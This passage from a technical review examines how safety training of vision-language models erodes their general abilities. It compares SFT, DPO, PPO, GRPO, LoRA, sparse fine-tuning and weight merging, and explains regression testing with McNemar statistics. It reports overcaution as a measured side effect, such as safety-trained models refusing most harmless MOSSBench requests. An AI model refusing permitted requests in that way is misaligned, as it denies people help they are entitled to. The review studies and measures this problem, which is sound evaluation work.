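An invented example shows how different the distances can be. Suppose that a model responds safely to a harmful request 30% of the time, in many different wordings. The nearest model that always responds safely keeps those replies in the same proportions and drops the rest. Its distance from the starting model is

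$$D_{\text{KL}} = -\log 0.3 \approx 1.2$$

Suppose that training instead teaches the model to give one fixed refusal, which the starting model would have written once in 100 million attempts. The distance is now

$$D_{\text{KL}} = -\log 10^{-8} \approx 18.4$$

Both models are perfectly safe on this request, but the second has moved about 15 times as far. Rejection sampling pushes a model toward something like the first, because it trains on the best of the model's own replies. Reinforcement learning does too, because it raises the probability of the model's own sampled replies that earned a high reward. SFT on stock refusals pushes a model toward the second.

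The distance in this example is measured on a single harmful request, while forgetting affects answers about everything else, such as circuits and French verbs. The two are connected only because the same weights produce all the answers, so a larger change to one answer is likely to disturb the others more. Two studies provide some support for this connection. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, models trained on more rewritten safety examples stayed closer to the starting model and reasoned better, and Zhu and colleagues reduced benchmark losses by penalizing changes in output probabilities. Li and colleagues suspected that β would affect forgetting for the same reason, but they compared values only on LLaVA-Bench, where 0.1 scored 77.4 and 0.5 scored 75.3, so their results are little evidence about lost knowledge.

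### Reinforcement learning on unsafe images

Some methods write the distance into the objective. Qu, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in Vision Language Models in Identifying Unsafe Concepts*, trained LLaVA-7B to judge whether an image is safe, for example to show on social media. Leaving out a small bonus for varied replies, their objective was

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

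where R is the reward for reply y. The penalty grows quickly with distance. For a model that originally refuses 5% of requests, moving to 10% costs about 0.02 and moving to 50% costs about 0.83, before multiplying by β. It covers only replies to the training prompts, however, and doesn't check how the model answers anything else.

In each round, LLaVA wrote replies, a small text classifier checked whether they gave the right verdict, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted LLaVA's weights. The reward also included a bonus for length, because LLaVA could otherwise be rewarded for answering "No" to every unsafe picture without explanation. The training images came from a set of about 1,570 showing 75 unsafe concepts, matched with an equal number of ordinary photographs.

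Qu and colleagues trained two other copies, one with SFT and one with DPO. GPT-4V often refused to discuss the unsafe images, so they wrote one fixed template for the answers, with blanks for the verdict and the concept's name. For DPO, the worse answer was the same template with the opposite verdict. The table gives percentages. MME consists of yes-or-no questions, and the general average is the mean of MME and LLaVA-Bench.

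| LLaVA-7B | Unsafe images judged correctly | Safe images judged correctly | MME | LLaVA-Bench | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.0 | 96.2 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| SFT | 97.4 | 98.0 | 74.3 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| DPO | 31.3 | 98.3 | 70.2 | 61.0 | 65.6 |
| PPO | 88.4 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 59.1 | 68.7 |

SFT gave the best results on the task but reduced general ability by 15.0 points. PPO reduced it by 2.1 points, though it did worse on the task, with a false alarm rate on safe images 4 points higher. Qu and colleagues attribute PPO's small drop in general ability to the KL penalty.

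The templates are at least as likely an explanation. SFT lost 4.4 points on yes-or-no questions but 25.6 on LLaVA-Bench, which requires full replies, and human raters gave its explanations of the images 1.98 out of 5, against 4.68 for PPO. A model that had learned one short template would produce this pattern. PPO training didn't use the template, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of varied answers in the model's own words. A fourth method, rejection sampling on LLaVA's correct replies, would have helped separate them.

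In this study, the model trained with DPO lost 5.2 points of general ability and got worse at spotting unsafe images, even though DPO used a reference model and a learning rate 15 times lower than the other two methods. Li and colleagues got good results with the same loss, using answer pairs that LLaVA had written. The source of the answers may therefore matter more than the choice between SFT and DPO, although the two studies also differ in task, model size and learning rate.

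Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a small loss of ability either. Li and colleagues list scores for LLaVA-RLHF-13B, an earlier model trained with PPO on human preferences. It scored slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5-13B on MT-Bench, at 6.18, but 7.3 points lower on MMBench. LLaVA-RLHF had its own data and a longer training process, so the comparison with DPO is loose, but its drop on MMBench is more than ten times DPO's.

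### Rewarding safe reasoning

A newer method goes further and rewards the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SaFeR-VLM*, trained Qwen2.5-VL with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes five replies to each request, and a separate reward model scores them for safety, logic and agreement with the image. Each reply's advantage is its score relative to the others in the group:

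$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{s}$$

Here R_k is the total score of reply k, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If the reward model classifies a reply as unsafe, the model explains what was wrong and tries again, and training uses the corrected version.

The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score on six benchmarks rose from 49.26% to 81.91%, and its helpfulness score rose from 73.29% to 84.45%. Yi and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time to the 3-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the answers raised safety from 35.81% to 58.56%, rewarding the reasoning too raised it to 63.83%, and adding the second attempts raised it to 70.15%. Helpfulness increased at every step.

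GPT-4o-mini gave these helpfulness scores to replies on the same six safety benchmarks, so they would not reveal a loss of general abilities such as mathematics or chart reading. They do show that the model didn't become safe by giving bare refusals, which GPT-4o-mini rated as unhelpful.

The distance argument also applies less directly to this method. Yi and colleagues' published objective has no KL penalty. It limits each update relative to the model that wrote the current batch of replies, and that model changes during training, so many small updates can still take the model far from where it started. The method also takes a lot of compute. Every request needs five replies, the unsafe ones need a second attempt, and the reward model occupied two of the eight GPUs.

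### Low-rank updates

Developers can leave the data and the objective alone and restrict the weights instead. LoRA, the most common way to do this, freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

The number s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 128, B is 4,096 by 128 and A is 128 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million, which saves a lot of memory. It seems plausible that adjusting fewer numbers would also make the model forget less.

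The evidence that LoRA preserves ability is weak. Li and colleagues used LoRA with rank 128 in every run, and standard SFT still lowered LLaVA's AlpacaEval score by 29 points. Qu and colleagues used the same rank, and SFT lowered general ability by 15 points. Neither group trained the full weights for comparison, so LoRA may have prevented even larger losses. But Chen, Cong and colleagues made that comparison on their eight tasks, and LoRA reduced the average drop by less than 2 points. A low-rank update can change every output of a layer, and a habit such as always answering with one word is simple enough for such an update to represent.

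### Sparse updates

Sparse fine-tuning trains a small selection of the original weights and freezes the others. Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, choose them by estimating how much each weight affects the model's output. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to unit i of a layer, the importance score is

$$S_{ij} = \lVert J_i\rVert \cdot |W_{ij}| \cdot |h_j|$$

Here h_j is the strength of the incoming signal, and J_i measures how much the final output changes when unit i changes. A large weight that carries a strong signal to a sensitive unit gets a high score. The method trains only the lowest-scoring weights, typically 10%, and freezes the rest.

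Computing the scores doesn't require the model's original training data. Hwang and colleagues feed the model random tokens, have it generate 64 texts from them, and average the scores over those texts. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.89 with one based on real questions. They compute the scores once, before fine-tuning, which then needs about as much memory as usual.

One study fine-tuned all 28 language layers of NVILA-Lite-2B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 examples from ImageNet-R, where the task is to name the object shown in drawings, sculptures and other artworks. The table gives accuracy on that task and the average on six general image tests. Before training, the model scored 22.2% on ImageNet-R and averaged 62.3% on the general tests.

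| Weights trained | General average, random choice (%) | General average, Model-Dowser (%) | ImageNet-R, Model-Dowser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5 | 56.6 | 90.5 |
| 25% | 49.0 | 53.0 | 91.7 |
| 50% | 39.2 | 47.5 | 92.2 |
| 75% | 25.6 | 35.5 | 92.5 |
| 90% | 20.4 | 24.9 | 92.6 |

Training every weight gave a score of 92.3% on the new task, ImageNet-R, but left a general average of 13.8%. Training a random tenth of the weights gave 90.7% on ImageNet-R and a general average of 54.5%. Choosing the tenth by importance added another 2.1 points to the general average. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training fewer weights, at least when the share is small. The choice of weights matters more when half of them are trained, where choosing by importance adds 8.3 points.

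Some of the losses look like format bias, although Hwang and colleagues describe them as catastrophic forgetting. They also fine-tuned the last 20 layers of the same model on IconQA, the set of questions about simple diagrams.

| Test | Usual answer | Before (%) | All weights trained (%) | Model-Dowser, 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Word or phrase | 70.8 | 0.0 | 71.2 |
| OKVQA | Word or phrase | 51.2 | 0.1 | 50.7 |
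| OCRVQA | Word or phrase | 69.4 | 1.1 | 69.0 |
| GQA | Word or phrase | 62.3 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| MMBench, English | Letter | 78.1 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| MMBench, Chinese | Letter | 42.2 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| IconQA | New task | 0.1 | 95.0 | 92.0 |

Ordinary training reduced scores on all four free-answer tests to about zero, but left multiple-choice scores unharmed or improved. The model most likely answered everything with a letter, much as Qwen2.5-VL answered everything with a number after learning to count. It probably had not forgotten how to read text in pictures, since it gained 17 points in Chinese. Training only 10% of the weights taught the new task nearly as well and left the old answer formats intact. It is unclear why the habit of answering with a letter then stayed confined to IconQA, since a tenth of the weights should be enough to encode it everywhere.

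### Merging with the original weights

Merging starts from a finished model and moves its weights part of the way back. In the general form, each merged weight is

$$w_i = w_i^{\text{ft}} + \lambda_i\left(w_i^{\text{start}} - w_i^{\text{ft}}\right)$$

where w^ft is the fine-tuned weight, w^start is the one before training, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Merging methods differ mainly in how they choose λ.

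Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, derive it from the shape of the two losses. Near its minimum, a loss rises roughly with the square of the distance, and the curvature h gives the steepness. Moving a weight a fraction λ of the way back raises the loss on the new task in proportion to h^ft λ². Leaving it short of its old value raises the general loss in proportion to h^start (1 − λ)². The λ that minimizes the sum is

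$$\lambda_i = \frac{\alpha\,h_i^{\text{start}}}{h_i^{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,h_i^{\text{start}}}$$

where α sets how much general ability counts. If α is 1 and the general loss is three times as steep as the new one, the weight moves three quarters of the way back. A second version, called hard mixing, makes an all-or-nothing choice. It fully restores a fixed share of the weights, those that matter most for general tasks and least for the new one, and leaves the rest as they are.

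They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge as well as the picture. The general column is an average over eight tests.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | General average (%) | ScienceQA (%) | OKVQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.1 | 70.4 | 52.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 50.4 | 24.5 | 58.0 |
| Soft mixing | 64.2 | 69.3 | 59.8 |
| Hard mixing | 65.7 | 70.6 | 60.2 |

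Hard mixing recovered all but 0.4 points of a 15.7-point loss, and the merged model did better on OKVQA than the fine-tuned one. But merging can lower performance on the fine-tuned task. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on Flickr30k captions instead, the general average fell from 66.1% to 53.6%. Soft mixing restored it to 63.8% but lowered the caption score from 53.6 to about 48, a figure calculated from their combined score.

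The method makes the strong simplifying assumptions that both models are at a minimum of their losses and that each weight acts independently of the others. It also needs data to estimate the curvature, including eight examples from each general task. These appear to be the same tasks that the benchmarks test, so the method may protect other abilities less.

Ratzlaff and colleagues used a simpler rule to restore language skills after visual instruction tuning. They compared LLaVA-1.6-Mistral with the original Mistral, selected the weights that differed most, and moved each one back toward its original value by the same fraction of the difference. (The formula in the paper subtracts in the wrong order, which would move the model further from Mistral and contradicts the paper's description and results.) A fraction of about 0.1 recovered most of the lost language performance and improved scores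 on three of five image tests. Larger fractions brought the language scores closer to Mistral's but lowered the image scores.

They assumed that the largest differences mark language weights that visual training had damaged. Yu and Ananiadou assumed nearly the opposite in *Locate-then-Merge*. Their method preserves the neurons that changed most, because these likely hold the new visual skills, and reduces the smaller changes elsewhere. Both groups report that their merging helps, so partly restoring the original weights may matter more than which weights are restored.

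Merging seems to work less well when training reaches a model's early layers. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the last 20 layers of NVILA-Lite-2B on ImageNet-R, an older merging method called ModelTailor had a general average of 33.4%, compared with 58.8% for their own sparse training. They found that merging methods worked when only the later layers had changed but failed when the early ones had too. Yang and colleagues trained only the last 12 layers of LLaVA and the last 6 of Qwen2.5-VL, so their results don't show whether using curvature would solve this problem.

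The sparse and merging experiments all used ordinary tasks or visual instruction tuning, not safety data. After safety training, moving the weights back towards those of a model that complied with harmful requests may also restore that compliance, a risk that doesn't arise with OKVQA. A fair test on a VLGuard-trained model would have to measure its attack success rate as well as its general scores.

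## How benchmarks can detect a loss, and what they miss

After training on VLGuard, InternVL2.5-8B scored 52.67% on MMMU, down from 54.33%. Ding and colleagues used the benchmark's 900-question validation set, so the drop amounts to 15 questions. The trained model also refused 42.5% of MSSBench's safe requests and most of the harmless ones in MOSSBench. A developer who checked only MMMU would probably have approved it. Developers need tests that cover the abilities at risk and a way to tell a real drop from noise.

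### Running a regression test

A regression test runs the same benchmark on a model before and after training. The basic procedure is short:

1. Fix the starting model, meaning the exact checkpoint from which the training began.
2. Fix everything else that affects the score: prompts, worked examples, image resolution, decoding settings, the limit on answer length and the version of the scoring program.
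3. Run both models on the same questions and save every reply in full.
4. Sort the questions into those that both models got right, those that both got wrong, those that turned wrong and those that turned right.
5. Read the replies that turned wrong, and count refusals, unreadable answers and real mistakes separately.
6. Compare the results with limits chosen before training, such as a loss of at most 2 points on any benchmark and a rise of at most 5 points in refusals of harmless requests.

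Using identical prompts can distort a comparison between a model and its starting version. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 text-only models with their starting versions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They asked every model to reason step by step and answer in a fixed multiple-choice format, but gave worked examples only to the base models, which had no instruction tuning and needed to see the format. Without the examples, a base model's unfamiliarity with the format would have looked like a lack of knowledge, and later training would have appeared to add knowledge. A developer can check for this problem by running the test once with identical prompts and once with prompts that suit each model. A loss that appears only with identical prompts probably comes from the format.

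Decoding settings matter because many models choose tokens partly at random. Harmon and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, at which even an unchanged model will answer some questions differently from one run to the next. Always taking the most likely token removes most of this noise. Running the starting model twice shows how many answers change without any training.

Reading a model's replies can change the conclusion drawn from its benchmark score. Harmon and colleagues found large losses in the OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on reasoning about programming. But when the answer options were numbers, these models often replied with the number instead of the option's letter. Other code-trained models put their answers inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues concluded that the measured loss depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted answers.

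Comparing reply lengths is a quick way to decide which replies to read first, and a sharp drop on harmless requests is a warning sign. Ding and colleagues published speed measurements to show that their MIRage training doesn't slow a model down, and reply length can be roughly estimated from these. After the training, Qwen2-VL's replies to the harmful requests in the hardest MIS test set shrank from about 510 tokens to 160, while its replies to MSSBench's safe requests grew slightly, from about 170 to 190.

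Setting the limits in advance matters because a developer with enough benchmarks can usually find an average that looks acceptable. A developer can also easily mistake noise for a loss. If each of eight independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 34%.

### When a fall is more than noise

Suppose that b questions turn wrong after training, c turn right, and the benchmark has N questions. Then

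$$\text{fall} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The z statistic, which comes from McNemar's test, uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If training made no overall difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to go either way, and b − c would typically be about as large as the square root of b + c. By chance, z would be above about 2 or below about −2 only 5% of the time.

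For example, suppose that on a 900-question benchmark, 60 answers change from right to wrong and 40 change from wrong to right. The score falls by 2.2 points, and z is 20/√100 = 2.0. This is borderline evidence of a loss, since the exact probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 5.7%. If 200 answers change from right to wrong and 180 change from wrong to right, the score falls by the same amount, but z is only 20/√380, or about 1.0, so the drop could easily be noise.

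However, a low z is not evidence that the model is unharmed. The 95% range for the true fall is about 0 to 4.4 points in the first case, but in the second it runs from a gain of 2.0 points to a loss of 6.5, so the noisier test is less able to rule out a serious loss. With only 900 questions, a developer could be confident that the loss is under 2 points only if the score did not fall at all and fewer than about 85 answers changed.

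Ding and colleagues don't report b and c, but the totals allow some conclusions about InternVL2.5. Its 15-question fall on MMMU reaches a z of 1.96 only if at most 57 of the 900 answers changed between right and wrong. On the multi-image part of MMT-Bench, it lost 2.02 points, or about 63 of 3,127 questions, which would be significant even if almost a third of the answers had changed this way. The two falls are similar in percentage points, but the larger benchmark gives much better evidence of a real loss.

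The MOSSBench totals are enough to test the increase in refusals without item-level data. Refusals rose from 17 to 262 out of 300 requests. Since the starting model refused only 17, at most 17 requests could have changed from refused to answered, so z is at least 14.7.

### Testing the 0.83-point gain

The same reasoning applies to gains, such as InternVL2.5's average increase of 0.83 points after MIRage. The table shows the change on each benchmark as a number of questions.

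| Benchmark | Questions | Change (points) | Change (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Bench | 1,495 | +0.20 | +3 |
| MMStar | 1,500 | +0.26 | +4 |
| MMMU | 900 | +0.67 | +6 |
| MuirBench | 2,600 | +2.80 | +73 |
| MMT-Bench, multi-image | 3,127 | +0.22 | +7 |

Let d be the share of questions that changed in either direction, and assume that it was the same on every benchmark. The standard error of the average change is then roughly

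$$SE = \frac{1}{5}\sqrt{d\sum_{j=1}^{5}\frac{1}{N_j}}$$

If the result changed on 10% of the questions, the standard error is 0.36 points and z is 2.3. If it changed on 20%, z is only 1.7. The gain is significant if the share of changed results is below about 14%, but nobody has published that share, so a proper test isn't possible.

MuirBench is a clearer case, because a gain of 73 questions would be significant even if half the answers had switched between right and wrong. The other four benchmarks gained 0.34 points on average, which gives a z of 0.8 if 10% of answers switched. The model probably improved on MuirBench, but there is no good evidence that it improved on the other four.

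Whether the training helps across benchmarks in general is a separate question, and for that each benchmark counts as one observation. Zhu and colleagues used a paired t-test on task averages in this way to compare their training methods. For the five changes in the table, the mean is 0.83 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so

$$t = \frac{0.83}{1.12/\sqrt{5}} \approx 1.66$$

With five benchmarks, chance would produce a value this far from zero about 17% of the time. It is reasonable to say that MIRage did no measurable harm to these averages, but there is not yet good evidence that it improved general ability.

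### Matching tests to losses

A benchmark can't detect the loss of a skill it doesn't test, however careful the statistics. The next table pairs abilities with suitable tests. Its last column gives the smallest drop in score that would reach a z of 1.96, assuming that results changed on 15% of the questions.

| Ability at risk | Test | Questions | Smallest detectable fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
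| Factual knowledge in text | MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 |
| Written mathematical reasoning | MATH | 5,000 | 1.1 |
| Following exact instructions | IFEval | 541 | 3.3 |
| Low-level visual perception | Q-Bench | 1,495 | 2.0 |
| Questions that need the image | MMStar | 1,500 | 2.0 |
| University-level questions with images | MMMU | 900 | 2.5 |
| Using several images | MuirBench | 2,600 | 1.5 |
| Using several images | MMT-Bench, multi-image | 3,127 | 1.4 |
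| Answering harmless requests that look risky | MOSSBench | 300 | 4.4 |

Open-ended tests such as MT-Bench and MM-Vet don't fit in the table because each reply gets a grade instead of a right or wrong mark. For these, the developer can subtract the old grade from the new one for each request and compare the average difference with its standard error, s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the N differences. If s were 2 grade points on MT-Bench's 160 replies, the average change would need to exceed about 0.3, or two standard errors, to stand out. The same method works for document tests such as DocVQA, which give partial credit for nearly correct answers.

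These tests are worth running because they can reveal losses that multiple-choice tests understate. After VLGuard training, Qwen2-VL lost about 7 points on MMStar but more than 23 on MM-Vet. To measure over-refusal, a developer needs harmless requests with and without pictures. Repeating some with a plain white image helps show whether the mere presence of a picture triggers refusals.

A model trained in several stages is best tested after each one. Zhu and colleagues did this with eight benchmarks. If they had tested LLaVA-OneVision only after the stage on medical questions, they would have missed most of the drop in its scores after the counting stage.

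### Counting what a model lost and gained

An average can also stay level while many individual answers change. Harmon and colleagues argue that this matters especially for knowledge, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count questions that went from right to wrong as forgetting (F) and questions that went from wrong to right as "backward transfer" (BT). The change in accuracy is BT − F, so an unchanged score could mean that no answers became right or wrong, or that 15% became wrong and a different 15% became right.

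Guessing inflates both counts. Two models that answer yes-or-no questions entirely at random will show 25% forgetting, although neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a model either knows the answer or picks one of k options at random. If a is its accuracy, wrong guesses make up 1 − a of its answers, and lucky guesses make up (1 − a)/(k − 1). An apparent case of forgetting arises when a lucky guess before training is followed by a wrong answer afterwards, so the expected share is

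$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{(1-a_{\text{pre}})(1-a_{\text{post}})}{k-1}$$

They subtract this from F and set any negative result to zero. The expected share of lucky gains is the same, so the correction changes the net difference only when a negative result is set to zero.

Suppose that accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions and no answers turn right. F is 10%, the chance share is 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 2%, and corrected forgetting is 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

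For InternVL2.5 on MMMU, treating every question as having four options, the formula predicts that guessing alone would change about 65 answers from right to wrong and 65 from wrong to right. The observed fall of 15 correct answers would have a z of only about 1.3. But the formula assumes the two models guess independently. A lightly trained model probably repeats many of its old guesses, so the true number of changes may be much smaller and the evidence for a loss somewhat stronger.

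Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected figure also can't show whether knowledge is gone. After Zhu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL to count, its score on AI2D fell from 82.9% to zero. If all the questions had four options, corrected forgetting would be 77.2%, the most the formula allows from that starting score. The model would appear to have forgotten everything it knew about AI2D's diagrams, yet it scored 75.6% after two more training stages on other skills.

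Across 12 text benchmarks, Harmon and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting overall, with the largest losses in culture and general knowledge and substantial gains in mathematics. When they merged OpenThinker-7B with its starting model, they found a small overall gain but also moderate forgetting, which an average score would have hidden. For two other models, mixing in even a small share of the original weights made performance worse. They tested only merges of two text-only models, but their findings are a reason not to assume that the good results for merging in VLMs will hold in every case.

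### Two recent uses

Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Instruction*, used MMLU to check whether a small language model lost general knowledge when trained on Panasonic's technical documents. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one written by a Qwen model and one by Claude Opus 4.6, and tested it on all 14,042 MMLU questions before and after. The score fell from 72.13% to 70.87% with the Qwen-written data and to 72.08% with the Claude-written data.

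The fall of 1.26 points is about 177 questions. That is too large for the choice of questions to explain, since it would be significant even if more than half of the answers had switched between right and wrong. The fall was uneven, with a drop of roughly 10 points on subjects that involve moral reasoning. A 10-point drop on a subject that supplies a tenth of the questions lowers the overall score by only 1 point, so a breakdown by subject is worth publishing. But with 57 subjects, about three would show a "significant" change by chance, so the small gains that Bakhtiari and colleagues report in subjects such as international law may be due to chance.

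They attribute the better retention to the higher quality of the Claude-written data. That may be right, but this training set was also about twice as large, with 25,252 examples against 12,557. MMLU is also a lenient test of this training because both use multiple-choice questions. A model could have kept its MMLU score while losing the ability to write a good letter or follow a detailed instruction.

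In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a much broader set of tests. They fine-tuned two text-only models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 12 narrow tasks and measured general ability on 15 benchmarks. They used one version of a public evaluation program to keep the prompts and scoring rules fixed.

Their aim was to repair the damage without retraining the model. A small side network reads the model's internal states and adds a correction just before the model chooses its next token:

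$$h' = h + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

Here h is the model's final hidden state, and λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes the gate towards 1 for general requests, so that the correction applies, and towards 0 for requests from the narrow task, so that the model keeps its new skill. The fine-tuned weights do not change.

A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the side network for each new model. Its input is a "fingerprint" that records how the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original's on 150 general prompts. Tang and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on models from nine of the narrow tasks and tested it on models from the other three. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score.

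The table gives results in percent for Qwen2.5-7B after it learned to classify contract clauses. The averages come from the individual scores that Tang and colleagues report.

| Test | Original | After contract training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tests with given options, average | 65.8 | 61.3 | 66.9 |
| MATH | 39.3 | 3.6 | 39.4 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 56.1 | 22.0 | 34.8 |
| MBPP (writing code) | 63.8 | 28.8 | 41.8 |
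| All 15 tests, average | 63.3 | 52.6 | 61.2 |

After contract training, the model had lost only 4.5 points on multiple-choice tests, but it could hardly complete a written mathematics problem. A developer who ran only multiple-choice tests would have badly underestimated the loss.

The repair restored the mathematics score with a side network 0.13% the size of the model, which suggests that the model still had most of the ability. But the same repair raised Llama-3.1-8B's MATH score from zero to only 10.8%, about half its original 19.9%.

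### Averages that cancel

The repaired Qwen2.5 model averages 2.1 points below the original but is still more than 20 points worse at writing code. Gains on multiple-choice tests offset much of that loss in the average. On ARC-Challenge, for instance, the repaired model scored 65.4%, compared with the original's 51.4%. Some of these gains probably come from training on similar questions, since Tang and colleagues trained the repair networks on labelled examples from the same benchmarks' training sets. The figure of 93.4% therefore combines recovered ability with newly learned skill at these tests.

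Similarly, in Ding and colleagues' results, text-only safety data with 500 general examples lowered InternVL2.5's five-benchmark average by 1.39 points, while MMMU alone fell by 5.95. A separate limit on the loss for each benchmark would have caught the MMMU drop, which a limit on the average would probably have missed.

### Scoring that hides refusals

A program can score a multiple-choice question by reading the model's written reply, or by supplying each possible answer and checking which one the model assigns the highest probability. Tang and colleagues used the second method, which doesn't require a written reply, for their 12 tests with given options.

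A model that refuses every question could get a perfect score under the second method, as long as it still ranks the right option above the others, so this method can't detect over-refusal. It can help explain a loss, though. If the model ranks the options as accurately as before but its score on written answers has fallen sharply, the ability is probably still there. If both have fallen by the same amount, forgetting is more likely. The refusal formula discussed earlier requires the share of questions the model declined, which a developer can calculate only from saved replies.

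### Questions that don't need the picture

A VLM can sometimes answer a question about an image from the text alone. The MMStar paper found this problem in many earlier benchmarks, and MMStar's 1,500 questions were selected partly to avoid it. On a benchmark without such screening, a model could lose some of its ability to use images but keep much of its score.

Running a benchmark with and without its pictures can reveal a loss in a model's ability to use them. Suppose a model scores 60% with pictures and 30% without them before alignment training, and 58% and 40% afterwards. The score with pictures has fallen by only 2 points, but the pictures now add 18 points instead of 30. The model has become better at guessing from the text and probably worse at using the pictures.

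### Leaked and saturated questions

The MMStar paper also raises the problem of leaked test questions in training data. A leak can make a regression test overstate or understate a loss. If the starting model had memorized some answers, losing them would look like a loss of reasoning. If the general data in the new training contains similar questions, training on them could hide a real loss. Fresh questions that neither model has seen are the best protection, though they are expensive to write.

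Saturation, where the best models get nearly everything right, is a smaller problem for detecting losses than for measuring progress, because a fall from 98% to 90% is easy to see. But a model may keep answering easy questions correctly long after it has started to fail at hard ones. The strongest models already do well on DailySafe, so it may soon be of little use for detecting subtle damage to them. Very small tests are a problem too. For example, COPA, one of the 15 benchmarks in *HyperRepair*, has only 100 questions, so each one changes the score by a full percentage point.

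### Judge models and single runs

Open-ended replies usually need a judge, often another language model, and judges make mistakes. If a judge mislabels 10% of refusals as answers and 10% of answers as refusals, a true rise of 20 points in the refusal rate will look like a rise of 16. Random errors like these only shrink the difference. Errors caused by a change in style are worse, because they can make a model seem to have lost an ability when it has only become more cautious in tone. For example, MSSBench's rules count a helpful answer with a safety warning as an error. The developer should use one fixed version of the judge to grade both models' replies, with the models' names hidden, and check a sample by hand.

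Training is another source of error. Two runs of the same recipe, with the examples in a different order, produce somewhat different models. A high z therefore shows that one particular model got worse, but not that the recipe would cause the same loss again. Training several copies would test this, but would take several times as much compute. Recent studies often still don't do it. Tang and colleagues list a single random seed for their fine-tuned models, and Bakhtiari and colleagues report one fully trained model for each dataset.

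### What developers publish

Developers' public reports contain parts of a regression test. The Qwen3-VL report gives language scores for the largest model and a text-only counterpart, which may not be the starting model. SafeLLaVA's developers published general image scores and the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

The main gap is the lack of item-level results. Harmon and colleagues say they will release the outcome for every question along with their code, which would let others repeat the analysis with a different correction for guessing or better answer extraction. Citing that work, Tang and colleagues note that overall scores can conceal gains and losses on individual questions, but they report only scores and a few example answers. Publishing every reply may be impractical when a benchmark's questions are private or the requests are harmful. Even then, a developer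 could report how many questions on each benchmark changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, so that anyone could calculate z.
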